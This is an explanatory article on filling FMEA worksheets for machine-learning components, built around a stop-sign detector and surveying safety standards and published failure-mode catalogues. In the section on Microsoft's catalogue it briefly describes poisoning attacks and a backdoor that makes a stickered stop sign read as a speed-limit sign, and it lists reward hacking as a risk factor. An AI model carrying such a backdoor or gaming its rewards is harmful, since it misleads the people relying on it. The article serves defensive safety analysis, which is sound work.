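# Catalogues of machine-learning failure modes for FMEA worksheets

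## The FMEA worksheet and what a failure-mode catalogue adds to it

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out, before a product goes into use, how each of its parts could fail and what would follow. A team of engineers lists the ways each part could stop doing its job, traces the effects of each failure up to the whole system, and decides which failures call for a design change, a test or an alarm. The analysis assumes one failure at a time. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) is an early full statement of the method. Lindsey's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024), a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, still uses some of its definitions almost word for word. The international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA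 and FMECA)* (2018), covers processes as well as physical items. FMECA is a variant that also ranks failures by criticality.

### One row, column by column

The worksheet is a table with one row for each failure mode, which is a way an item can fail to perform its function. The usual columns hold the item and its function, the failure mode, its causes and effects, whatever detects or mitigates the failure, and the ratings. The column order varies. Lindsey, for instance, puts the likelihood rating between the causes and the effects, and the severity rating after the effects. The Department of Defense divides effects into those on the item itself, on the next larger assembly, and on the whole system.

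The table below shows a worksheet entry for an ordinary sensor, a pressure transmitter on a subsea tree (the assembly of valves on top of a seabed well). The item, mode, cause, final effect and ratings come from *FMEA / FMECA Worksheet (IEC 60812)*, software documentation from the Norwegian energy company Equinor. The function, intermediate effects and controls are plausible additions.

| Column | Entry |
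|---|---|
| Item | Pressure transmitter PT-101 |
| Function | Measure the pressure and send the value to the shutdown system |
| Failure mode | Drift high: the transmitted value creeps above the true pressure |
| Cause | Sensor degradation |
| Local effect | Reading too high |
| Next-level effect | Reading crosses the shutdown limit while the true pressure is normal |
| End effect | Spurious emergency shutdown, lost production |
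| Controls | Regular calibration; comparison with a second transmitter |
| Ratings | Severity 4, occurrence 5, detection 3; risk priority number 60 |

Severity rates how bad the effect is, occurrence how likely the failure mode is, and detection how hard it is to catch. Each rating here runs from 1 to 10. A team multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number (for example, 4 × 5 × 3 = 60) and ranks its rows by that number.

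The function column determines what counts as a failure. A drift of half a percent is a failure only if the specification allows less. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) cites a working rule from the car industry that engineers measure a failure mode in the same unit as the function. To help analysts think of modes, the Department of Defense requires them to check every output against six typical conditions: premature operation, failure to operate on time, intermittent operation, failure to stop on time, loss of output, and degraded output. A seventh entry covers anything else. Car makers use a similar list of seven function failure categories, from the joint FMEA handbook of the American and German industry associations AIAG and VDA.

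### Fault, error and failure, and why a cause can also be a mode

Safety engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near synonyms in everyday English. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the usual definitions. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to perform its function. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when the unit stops providing its function or provides it in a way other than required. In the transmitter, the degraded sensing element is the fault, the wrong pressure value inside the device is the error, and the wrong value on the output line is the failure.

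*Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* (Laprie), which builds on *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), describes the chain as a repeating sequence. A fault becomes active and produces an error, the error propagates and produces a failure, and that failure causes a fault in whatever depends on the unit. The transmitter's failure is an input fault for the shutdown system.

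The same event moves to a different column of the worksheet when the analysis moves up or down a level. In Lindsey's example, the failure mode is that a bearing does not move. One mechanism behind that mode is that the bearing has seized, and one cause of the seizure is a lack of lubrication. In a separate analysis of the lubrication system, "no lubricant delivered" would be the failure mode, with its own causes. Lindsey's ground rules therefore keep each analysis at a single level.

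"Mislabelled images", a common entry in lists for machine learning, moves in the same way:

| Item under analysis | Failure mode | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling step | Annotator gives a stop sign the wrong label | Unclear instructions for partly hidden signs |
| Training set | Set contains mislabelled images | Annotator gives a stop sign the wrong label |
| Detector | Detector misses a stop sign | Training set contains mislabelled images |
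| Vehicle | Vehicle does not halt at the sign | Detector misses a stop sign |

An engineer who finds "mislabelled images" in a catalogue has to decide which item the worksheet analyses before choosing a column for the entry. The example from here on is a stop-sign detector, and the item is the trained detector. Its failure modes are wrong outputs, and defects in its data, such as mislabelled images, are causes.

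### Libraries of failure modes for ordinary parts

An analyst can derive failure modes from the function alone or look up how parts of the same kind have failed. Lindsey names failure-mode dictionaries as a source for both modes and causes, along with older analyses and suppliers' worksheets. One series of these dictionaries goes back at least to *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions* (1991). Quanterion Solutions added more than 990,000 records from published reports, repair logs and failure analyses for *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions 2016* (2015), while the previous edition had 98,000 records.

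These books supply a list of modes and, for each mode, its share of all recorded failures. The shares matter because reliability data usually come as one failure rate for the whole part. Kneen (2018), in *Film resistor and capacitor failure modes and distributions*, compares two published distributions for film resistors, which are thin layers of resistive material on an insulating base:

| Failure mode | Military handbook MIL-HDBK-338B | Naval Surface Warfare Center, Crane |
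|---|---|---|
| Open circuit | 59% | 50% |
| Drift in resistance | 36% | 45% |
| Short circuit | 5% | 5% |

If a resistor fails ten times per billion hours, the first column assigns 5.9 of those failures to open circuits, 3.6 to drift and 0.5 to shorts. The Department of Defense builds this step into a criticality number for each mode:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α the mode's share of that rate, t the operating time, and β the probability that the mode leads to an effect of the given severity. The calculation assumes that the analyst has listed all of the part's potential modes, in which case the shares add up to one.

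That is a fair assumption for a resistor. The two sources list the same failure modes but give different percentages. The lists match because a strip of material between two terminals can do little except break, change its value or let current bypass it. Conventional catalogues work because many manufacturers make such parts in great numbers to common specifications, so the same failures recur and a failure in one circuit is good evidence about the next.

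The percentages in these books are less precise than their decimals suggest. In the sample entry for actuators from Quanterion Solutions, "spurious position change" makes up 43.8% of the main distribution. That figure represents seven failures out of sixteen, and the seven were converted from a source that reported only percentages. The main distribution also leaves out failures filed under "Unknown", which are 18.2% of the total, and "Other", a further 15%. The compilers raise the cut-off until at most seven classes remain, because they consider more than seven impractical in an analysis, so a mode's absence from the list is not evidence that it never occurs.

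These books also mix modes with causes. Quanterion Solutions defines a mode as the observable consequence of failure and a mechanism as the physical process behind it, yet the actuator list includes "Worn" alongside "Spurious position change". The compilers note that the transformer list has both "Shorted" and "Insulation Failure", and leave the user to merge the two or drop one. They also warn that the distributions are averages, and that environment, quality and age can shift them considerably.

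A catalogue without failure counts can still supply the rows of an FMEA worksheet, and people who know the part can estimate the numbers. For one of the company's power chips, Texas Instruments' *Failure Mode Distribution (FMD)* (2021) takes common failure modes from two functional safety standards and estimates each mode's share of failures from the size and complexity of the sub-circuits and from engineering judgement. It assigns 35% to no output and 45% to an output with the wrong voltage or timing.

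### How a learned component comes about

The Department of Defense excluded software from its standard. Software does not wear out, and two programs are rarely the same part, as two resistors are. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data, is even less like a resistor because nobody has written down how it behaves.

A learned stop-sign detector need contain no rule about red octagons. Its developers collect example images, the training data, and people attach the right answer to each one. This answer is the label: for a detector, a box around every sign and the name of its type. The model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that turns an image into boxes and names. A loss function scores how far the model's output lies from the label, and training is a search for the weights w that make the average loss over all n training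 images small:

minimise (1/n) × Σ L(f_w(x_i), y_i)

In this expression, x_i is an image, y_i is its label, f_w(x_i) is the model's output and L is the loss. The training program takes a batch of images, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves each weight slightly that way, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Much of what goes wrong later can be seen in that line. There, y_i is the recorded label, which may be wrong, and the program has no other information about the correct answer. A wrong label therefore affects the weights as much as a correct one. The sum also covers only images in the set, so if none of them shows fog, the calculation doesn't include performance in fog.

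A model can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers measure its performance on a test set that they don't use to adjust the weights. Engineers then convert the model to run on the car's computer. This computer usually has less memory and power than the training machine, so the conversion often stores the weights with fewer digits and replaces some operations with versions that suit the chip. The converted model's outputs can differ slightly from those of the tested model. In the field, the model typically runs with fixed weights on whatever images the camera delivers. These images have no labels, so a wrong output looks just like a right one unless it conflicts with information from another part of the vehicle.

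The detector can miss a sign even when every chip works and the code has no bug. If the miss comes from a limit in the detector's specification or performance, safety engineers call that limit a functional insufficiency.

### The stop-sign detector

Hawkins (2025) works through a detector of this kind in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a paper for BSI, the British standards body, that follows an automotive specification on AI safety. The first stage cleans up each camera frame and may reject it, for instance when it is too dark. The second draws a box around each object, and the third names the sign inside the box. The results go to a database of objects around the vehicle, which the driving software acts on.

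The dataset consists of about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Trained staff label the images, mostly by hand. The developers remove signs that do not occur on British roads, set aside 20% of each class for internal testing, and add synthetic images because heavy rain is too rare in the originals. The target vehicle's camera differs from the one that took the images, but Hawkins accepts this because the resolution is identical and the performance comparable. Training starts from the weights of a network that had been used in an autonomous truck. People outside the development team then build a separate verification set.

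Three safety requirements apply to the detector:

- It must detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where such a sign is within 80 metres.
- It must not report a stop sign where there is none. The wording, "with a probability > 99% per frame", allows two readings: false reports in fewer than 1% of frames, or no false report made with more than 99% confidence.
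- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera taking ten frames a second records the sign in almost sixty frames. A detector that meets the 95% figure could miss the sign in about three of them, which does little harm if the misses are scattered. But if the 95% is an average over all frames, a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame would also pass. Some causes, such as fog or a label error that affects one type of sign, make misses cluster.

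For development, Hawkins turns the three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false reports and the overlap between predicted and true boxes. The detector has to reach the target across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Because a good score on one component can offset a poor score on another, the developers must also show that a detector that reaches 0.90 meets all three requirements.

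The detector's worksheet can begin with the failures that Hawkins names:

| Failure mode | Requirement breached | Possible effect on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign missed | 95% of frames within 80 m | Vehicle does not halt in time |
| Stop sign reported where none exists | No false reports | Needless stop, rear-end collision |
| Stop sign reported in the wrong place | Within 1.2 m | Abrupt braking for a sign that applies to other traffic |

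The failure-mode column is quick to fill in. For a learned component, most of the work is in the cause column, which IEC treats as optional. Each later section adds one row to this worksheet.

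## Failure causes listed in safety standards and assurance guidance

Few safety standards list causes that an engineer can copy straight into the cause column of an FMEA worksheet. Committees for cars, aircraft and general industrial safety have all written about learned components, but their lists mostly contain system properties, classes of error or development steps. The analyst has to work out which column each item belongs in.

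Hardly any of this material is binding. Ladkin (2024) explains in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that standards contain normative text, which sets requirements a company must meet if it claims to follow the standard, and informative text, which only gives guidance. He adds that the difference matters less outside standards committees, because courts take even informative documents as a guide to how the profession sees its own practice.

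### Insufficiencies and triggers in ISO 21448

Car makers use two older standards together. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a coding error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, so it is a better fit for learned components. Under ISO 21448, such a hazard arises from a functional insufficiency combined with a triggering condition, which is a circumstance on the road that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

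Suppose the stop-sign detector's training set contains hardly any images taken against a low sun. The weakness can sit in the weights for months without effect. Then the car drives west one evening and misses a sign. Both halves of that explanation belong in the worksheet, because they call for different controls. More training images reduce the insufficiency, while a check for glare deals with the trigger. The first new row for the detector could look like this, with illustrative ratings:

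| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Trained stop-sign detector |
| Function | Detect stop signs on the planned path within 80 m in 95% of frames |
| Failure mode | Stop sign missed |
| Cause: insufficiency | Too few training images with the sun behind the sign |
| Cause: trigger | Low sun in the camera's field of view |
| Local effect | No stop sign in the object database |
| End effect | Vehicle does not halt in time |
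| Controls | Tests across set ranges of glare; a glare check that slows the vehicle |
| Ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 4, detection 7; risk priority number 252 |

Annex D.2 of ISO 21448, "Implications for Machine Learning", applies the standard's ideas to learned components. It offers guidance but sets no requirements. In 2022, Egawa and Mariani listed it among the few standards texts on AI and safety that existed or were in preparation. Car makers now have a much longer treatment in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), which Hawkins followed for the stop-sign detector. This specification adopts the concepts of Annex D.2 and adds guidance on safety requirements, safety analysis and evidence for machine learning.

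### Root cause classes in ISO/PAS 8800

The specification covers unsafe vehicle behaviour from three sources, which ISO calls output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Simkin (2021) summarised the scope of an early draft as functional insufficiencies, classic systematic faults and random hardware faults. The first term has shifted from a weakness inside the component towards what appears at its output. In an FMEA worksheet, that is a shift from the cause column towards the failure-mode column, so an analyst who uses the published term still needs to enter a cause for it.

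Clause 6.7, "Error concepts, fault models and causal models", covers causes. It has three parts: a cause-and-effect chain, a set of root cause classes, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. ISO sells the specification for 227 Swiss francs, and the free preview stops before this clause. The table of contents lists the root cause classes on page 26 and the next part on page 27, so the classes take up about a page. That is enough room for broad classes but hardly enough for individual defects such as "annotators disagree about half-hidden signs".

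A list of this size works best as a check after the team has filled in the causes column. If the worksheet has no cause under one of the classes, the team has probably missed something. The chain helps keep entries in the right columns because the analyst has to state which event leads to which. The error classification helps with rating severity. For example, a predicted position that is half a metre off is an error, but it breaches no requirement on its own because the detector's third requirement allows 1.2 metres, while a missed sign at the same junction may cause a crash.

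ISO gives a reason for staying general. Applications of AI in vehicles differ so much, and the technology changes so fast, that the committee thought detailed requirements on the product or process impossible. It asks each project for its own assurance argument, a structured case that the AI elements are safe enough, and it uses the causal model to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures for that argument. Other parts of the specification help with other columns:

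- An informative annex of about fifteen pages on architectural and development measures can supply controls.
- Clause 13, on safety analysis, has a part on analysis from test results, so errors seen in testing can become rows.
- Clause 11 contains a separate safety analysis for datasets.

End effects have to come from elsewhere, since hazard and risk analysis of the whole vehicle is outside the specification's scope.

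The specification contains requirements for conformity, which bind a company that claims to conform or whose customer writes them into a contract. These requirements may soon change. ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, fourteen months after publication, though two preliminary projects for a revision in parts, 8800-1 and 8800-2, were both abandoned. The 2024 edition is still the published one, but a worksheet that cites a root cause class by clause number should also give the edition.

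### Risk factors in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI for all sectors, is the main document outside the car industry. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Like all technical reports, it is purely informative and contains no requirements to conform to or breach.

Its clause 8 reviews "properties and related risk factors", and these are a mixed lot. Some can cause a wrong output. Others make a wrong output harder to notice or its consequences harder to avoid. A low degree of transparency, for example, has never made a detector miss a sign. It makes the reason for the miss harder to find. The table sorts the factors by the place where they would do some good in the detector's worksheet:

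| Risk factor in TR 5469 | Place in the worksheet | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation and control | Severity, controls | With no driver watching, nobody corrects a missed sign |
| Transparency and explainability | Detection | Engineers cannot easily trace why the model missed a sign |
| Complex environment, vague specification | Function, cause | "Obscured sign" needs a limit before anyone can test it |
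| Data drift and concept drift | Cause | Road scenes or the meaning of signs change |
| Reward hacking, unsafe exploration | None for this detector | Both concern systems that learn from rewards or by trying out actions |
| Adversarial inputs | Cause | Someone alters a sign so that the model misreads it |
| Hardware faults | Cause | A memory fault changes a weight |
| Maturity of the technology | Occurrence | Little field experience stands behind the estimate |

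TR 5469 uses "data drift" for any difference between the inputs in use and the inputs in training. Its examples include seasonal change, a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, and a training set that left out important cases. An analyst should enter the gap in the training set separately from the other two, because it exists on the first day of use, whereas monitoring after deployment can catch the effect of a new sensor. The report defines concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, accompanied by a change in the distribution of the inputs. In its example, however, a machine speeds up and the safe distance for its operator grows, while the inputs stay the same. The example is the better guide to concept drift, in which the correct output for a given input changes.

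The clause on verification contains several usable causes that are not in the list of risk factors: wrong labels, which it describes as one of the primary causes of errors in learning, and bias and incompleteness in the training data. It also describes a difficulty that affects the controls column of every FMEA for a learned component. In ordinary safety software, engineers design each mitigation so that it does not interfere with the others, and test each one separately, but they cannot isolate changes to training data in this way. If developers add foggy images to address one row, retraining also changes how the detector behaves in glare, which belongs to another row. The team therefore has to review the ratings of all rows after each retraining.

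### Fault models and the one paragraph on process FMEA

The part of TR 5469 closest to FMEA is clause 11.5.2, on fault models. A fault model deliberately simplifies by grouping many real effects under one fault, so that an analyst can check every element of a system for it. The familiar hardware example is the "stuck-at" fault, which covers any physical damage that leaves a signal fixed at one value. The report gives no equivalent list for machine learning, but it names four aspects that a fault model should cover and suggests using guidewords to find the failure modes of each element, as in HAZOP. HAZOP is a hazard study method from the chemical industry that applies prompts such as "no" or "more" to each part of a design.

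The four aspects are enough to start with. Applied to the stop-sign detector, one guideword for each gives the following candidate causes:

| Aspect | Guideword | Candidate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets for training, validation and test | Less | Fewer images of damaged signs than the roads require |
| Machine learning model | Less | Input resolution too low for a sign at 80 m |
| Learning process | Early | Training stops before the model has learned rare sign types |
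| Link between machine learning and safety life cycles | Late | A new hazard reaches the data team after it has frozen the dataset |

The last of these is easy to overlook because it is a fault in the organisation, which no inspection of the data or code would reveal. Its control is a procedure. The report claims that a fault model is complete if the analyst has applied it to every element, but only at the model's own level of abstraction. For example, "less data" covers every shortage by definition, but an analyst can apply it without learning that damaged signs are scarce.

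Clause 11.5.3 covers process FMEA for offline training, which ends before the product goes into use. Engineers can apply the method to the training process to find and remove sources of bias and limitation, and they can add classification FMEA, a variant for perception systems that sort objects into classes. The clause is very short and contains no worked worksheet or list of steps or failure modes. In a process FMEA, the item would be a step, such as labelling. The self-driving truck company Torc has published a template that fills in such steps.

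The report also has a classification that an analyst can use to decide which parts need a new list. Class I technology fits existing safety standards. Class II fits them partly, and extra methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. The parts of one detector usually fall into several classes. The code libraries that execute the network can be Class I, while the deep-learning model itself is more likely Class II or III. For the chip, the report refers to the hardware fault models in IEC 61508-2 and ISO 26262-11. Conventional catalogues can therefore fill the hardware rows, and engineers can review the library code by existing methods, but these are not enough for the trained weights.

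### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin objects to TR 5469's underlying picture of an AI system. He quotes a passage that divides such a system into a model, which contains knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. He calls this kind of model an oracle because the rest of the system queries it. He grants that this description suits some systems, but says it does not suit adaptive control, one of the earliest safety-critical uses of neural networks. In NASA's trials with a modified F-15 fighter, a neural network helped to steer the aircraft and could compensate for lost control surfaces. Such a controller issues commands to the actuators instead of answering queries. It also contains the knowledge about the task, so Ladkin thinks engineers cannot treat it like a software library and leave it to existing standards.

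The passage he quotes differs from the published text of TR 5469, and he seems to have worked from a draft. In the published version, the two parts are a model and its parameters. The parameters carry the knowledge, and the model computes an output from them and the input. A neural controller fits that description well enough, because its weights are the parameters and its output can be a command or a prediction. The published wording therefore removes much of the architectural mismatch.

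His conclusion about adaptive control still holds, for a simpler reason. NASA's controllers could keep learning in flight, but the example classification in TR 5469 allows only offline learning where the AI is part of a safety function or could affect one. It offers little help to an analyst who has to assess a component that changes its weights in service.

The stop-sign detector has fixed weights and is an oracle in Ladkin's sense, so the objection doesn't apply to it. For such systems, he advises finding out which queries the rest of the system raises and whether the model is accurate on them. This is a good way to fill in the function column. The driving software needs the detector to report whether a stop sign applies to the planned path and how far away it is. Reports of signs on a parallel road matter only where a false one would make the car brake. Ladkin also identifies two properties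 of training that belong among candidate causes. Some networks behave differently if trained on the same data in a different order. Others are underspecified, which means that training can produce several models that score alike in tests but behave differently in use.

### The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

The same standards bodies are now turning the guidance of TR 5469 into a technical specification, which can contain requirements. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint working group brings together the AI committee of ISO and IEC and the IEC committee for functional safety. They first planned a single document. ISO/IEC closed that project at an early stage in May 2024, and the work continues as a series in three parts:

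| Part | Content | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| TS 22440-1 | Requirements | German project, started 26 February 2025 |
| TS 22440-2 | Guidance | German project, started 26 February 2025 |
| TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | Committee-draft ballot closed 11 April 2026 |

The entry for part 3 comes from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The entries for the other parts come from the project pages of DIN, the German standards institute, which are also titled *Artificial intelligence*. National bodies vote and comment on a committee draft, and it can still change a good deal before publication.

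Part 1 is the most relevant to worksheets. Its scope covers requirements on "properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques, and architectures", so a conforming company could have to address items that TR 5469 only discusses. The scope does not mention a list of failure modes or causes. Part 3 may be more useful in practice, since a worked example shows an analyst how others placed the risk factors. For now, TR 5469 is the text to cite, with its informative status stated.

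### Prompts and argument steps in safety-case guidance

Some guidance addresses failure causes through the argument that a system is safe. One example is UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), it requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning, so that a reader can follow the whole justification. Clause 8.5, on machine learning, consists largely of prompts, which are topics and pitfalls that developers have to consider, graded from mandatory to recommended. UL 4600 is voluntary unless a regulator or contract adopts it, but a company that claims conformity cannot simply skip the stronger prompts.

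The team usually has to turn a prompt into a question before adding a row to the worksheet. If the prompt concerns gaps in the training data, the team asks which gaps its own data have, and only the answer (such as "no stop signs partly covered by snow") is a cause. Prompts have an advantage over a plain list because the safety case records why the team thought a pitfall was irrelevant, so a later reviewer can disagree.

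AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, has six stages that follow the order of development: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern, which is a template of claims that developers support with their own evidence. The guidance is free and voluntary. Analysts can turn its claims into failure causes by negating them. In the data stage, for example, developers argue that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The stop-sign detector's data would not be relevant if the images did not resemble what the vehicle will see, and the change of camera in Hawkins's data is a possible example. A worksheet row would record Hawkins's reasons for accepting that change, so that analysts could review them if the vehicle's camera changed again.

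The most direct list of causes in this group comes from the National Academies themselves, in a research report without any standing as a standard. For errors in learned vision systems it gives these:

- The image itself is ambiguous, because the object is far away or the light or weather is poor.
- The training data have gaps or do not cover all the conditions of use.
- Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones.
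- The model relies on a coincidence in the data. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear.
- Human annotations are wrong: a box is missing, badly placed or carries the wrong class.

All five causes can go almost unchanged into the cause column of the stop-sign detector's worksheet, and they call for different controls. The ambiguous image differs from the others because retraining cannot restore detail that the camera never captured. For this cause, the National Academies recommend that the vehicle slow down and approach until it can recognise the object.

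They also describe a weakness in a common control. Designers often limit a system to its operational design domain and add a detector for when the vehicle leaves it. If that detector is a learned component, it makes errors too. The glare check in the low-sun row is an example. A team that relies on a learned glare check should give it its own row, with "glare not recognised" as the failure mode, before lowering any rating because of the check.

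### Aviation and the dispute over failure modes

Aviation has two main texts, and both concentrate on the development process. One is a 283-page concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), now at Issue 02, which gives guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It describes what EASA expects from applicants but does not have the force of a regulation.

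The second text, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is a joint document of two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Its committee hopes that regulators will accept it as a way of showing compliance. The first issue is limited to models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before deployment. It bars their use in functions whose failure would affect the aircraft more severely than "major", the middle of the usual severity scale. The draft lists objectives for each development step. An analyst can treat a missed objective as a cause in a process FMEA, much as with AMLAS.

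After the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments in April 2025, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The target has since slipped to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, which still lists the document as a draft. The title has also softened, from "Process Standard" in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) to "Development and Assurance considerations".

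The drafting committee argued over whether a trained model has failure modes and failure rates at all, a basic question for any FMEA of a learned component. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, put the question to a mailing list of safety engineers. He reported that opinion was split in the same way as over conventional software. EASA's proposed text accepted both concepts for learned models, which Pai thought inconsistent with the agency's position that software has neither.

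One position is that a trained model cannot fail at random, because software does not wear out. A model with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, however long it has been in use. On this view, a wrong output comes from a flaw introduced during development, and the remedy is a better development process rather than a failure statistic. SAE International and EUROCAE take this position in their August 2025 slides, which describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". The hardware running the model can fail at random, so engineers analyse it for random failures.

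The opposing argument is that a learned model produces wrong outputs even when its developers have done everything they set out to do. Hawkins's requirement allows a detector to miss a stop sign in up to 5% of the relevant frames. A detector that meets this requirement is "correct" in the committee's sense, but the system around it still needs protection against the misses. The same slides come close to a concession on this point, since they equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error.

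The second side's view of failure modes works better for a worksheet. "Stop sign missed" describes a failure to perform the function, whether the cause is wear, a bug or a gap in the data. Engineers can trace its effects without deciding how to classify the event.

Failure rates are harder to defend, at least in the form in which catalogues give them for resistors. Suppose the detector misses 2% of signs in ordinary light and 30% against a low sun. If low sun affects 5% of frames, the overall miss rate is

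0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

and the detector meets its requirement. On a route where low sun affects 20% of frames, the same weights give

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 30% = 7.6%

and it fails. Nothing in the model has changed. The rate belongs to the model and its surroundings together, so an occurrence rating for a learned component means little unless the worksheet also records the conditions that the team assumed.

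## Catalogues published by researchers and companies

Companies and research groups have published catalogues whose entries are more specific than those in the standards. An analyst can copy many of these entries into the cause column with little rewording. None of the catalogues below gives failure counts or shares like those for film resistors, so a team has to estimate every occurrence rating itself.

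### Attacks and accidents in one list

By 2019, researchers had published more than 200 papers in two years on attacks against machine learning, too many for most engineers or lawyers to follow. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) condenses this work into one list and adds failures that involve no attacker. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, revised the list after trying out an early version with Microsoft's security and machine-learning staff, 23 outside partners, and people in standards and government.

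The list has 17 entries. Eleven are intentional failures, which an attacker brings about. The other six are unintentional, and in these the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Typical entries are short:

| Entry | Type | Wording | Place in the detector's worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning attack | Intentional | "Attacker contaminates the training phase of ML systems to get intended result" | Cause |
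| Model stealing | Intentional | "Attacker is able to recover the model by constructing careful queries" | None |
| Common corruption | Unintentional | The system cannot handle "perturbations such as tilting, zooming, or noisy images" | Cause |

Each entry also has an example, usually from published research. For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues also state whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker must know about the model, and whether the attacker gains unauthorised access. The information on access is mainly for lawyers. In seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker gains no unauthorised access because they only submit inputs as any user could.

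An analyst working on the stop-sign detector can set six entries aside. Four are attacks that only extract information about the model or its training data and don't affect how the detector finds signs. The other two, reward hacking and side effects, concern systems that learn from rewards.

Two of the remaining entries use stop signs as examples. The entry on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone builds into a model during training, describes a classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign only when it carries a special sticker. The entry on incomplete testing describes a stop sign that the wind has knocked down, which is more likely on a real road than an attack on the model. A detector that reports no standing sign there is correct, so the failure belongs in the vehicle's worksheet, where a map of known signs could serve as a control.

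The list does not help with the controls column, because Siva Kumar and colleagues left out technical defences, which they say depend on the situation. Its main use has been in security work. Microsoft changed its development process so that engineers have a threat model to work through before they deploy a machine-learning system, and incident responders have a standard way to classify new weaknesses. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) organised the company's guide to triaging AI security bugs around the list, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* is organised around it too. Siva Kumar and colleagues give no figures on whether systems failed less often once the list was in use. They call it a "living document" and say that it may be incomplete.

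### Safety concerns for deep-learning perception

Engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts maker, wrote a catalogue for systems much closer to the stop-sign detector. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) list nine "safety concerns", defined as "underlying issues which may negatively affect the safety of a system", about the deep neural networks that interpret sensor data in cars. Each entry is a paragraph that explains how the problem arises from the way these networks learn. The entries include "Brittleness of DNNs", "Dependence on labeling quality" and "Inadequate separation of test and training data".

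The entry on separation shows the level of detail. Cars record images in sequences, so consecutive frames look nearly the same. If one frame goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the network is tested on an image almost identical to one it was trained on, and its score is too high. Developers cause a similar problem when they keep adjusting a network and repeating the same test until it passes.

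Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, revised the list after discussions with other engineers and safety experts. There are now 14 concerns in four categories, which are meant to help a company assign each concern to the right team:

| Category | Revised concern | Origin in the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of operational design domain | Data distribution |
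| Open-world context | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Data distribution |
| Open-world context | Distributional shift over time | Same |
| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Same, was "inadequate separation" |
| Data and data set preparation | Insufficient labeling quality | Same |
| Data and data set preparation | Susceptibility to (data) biases | Data distribution |
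| Data and data set preparation | Domain mismatch | Data distribution |
| DNN characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | New |
| DNN characteristics | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Extended from unreliable confidence |
| DNN characteristics | Brittleness | Same |
| DNN characteristics | Incomprehensibility | Same |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification, and implementation | New |
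| Analysis and evaluation | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Extended from safety in metrics |
| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Same |

The most useful change splits one broad concern, that the data are a poor approximation of the real world, into four. The distinction matters in Hawkins's stop-sign data, where the change of camera is a domain mismatch and the shortage of heavy rain is a gap in coverage. A team can test the new camera before launch, but it has to collect or generate the missing heavy-rain data.

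The two new concerns cover matters missing from the 2020 list. Willers and colleagues had treated the training process as a black box, whereas Abrecht and colleagues include the developers' choices, such as a loss function that penalises all mistakes equally even though mistaking a person for road is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck. The misalignment concern covers the gaps between what developers want, what they write down and what the network learns, including the underspecification that Ladkin describes.

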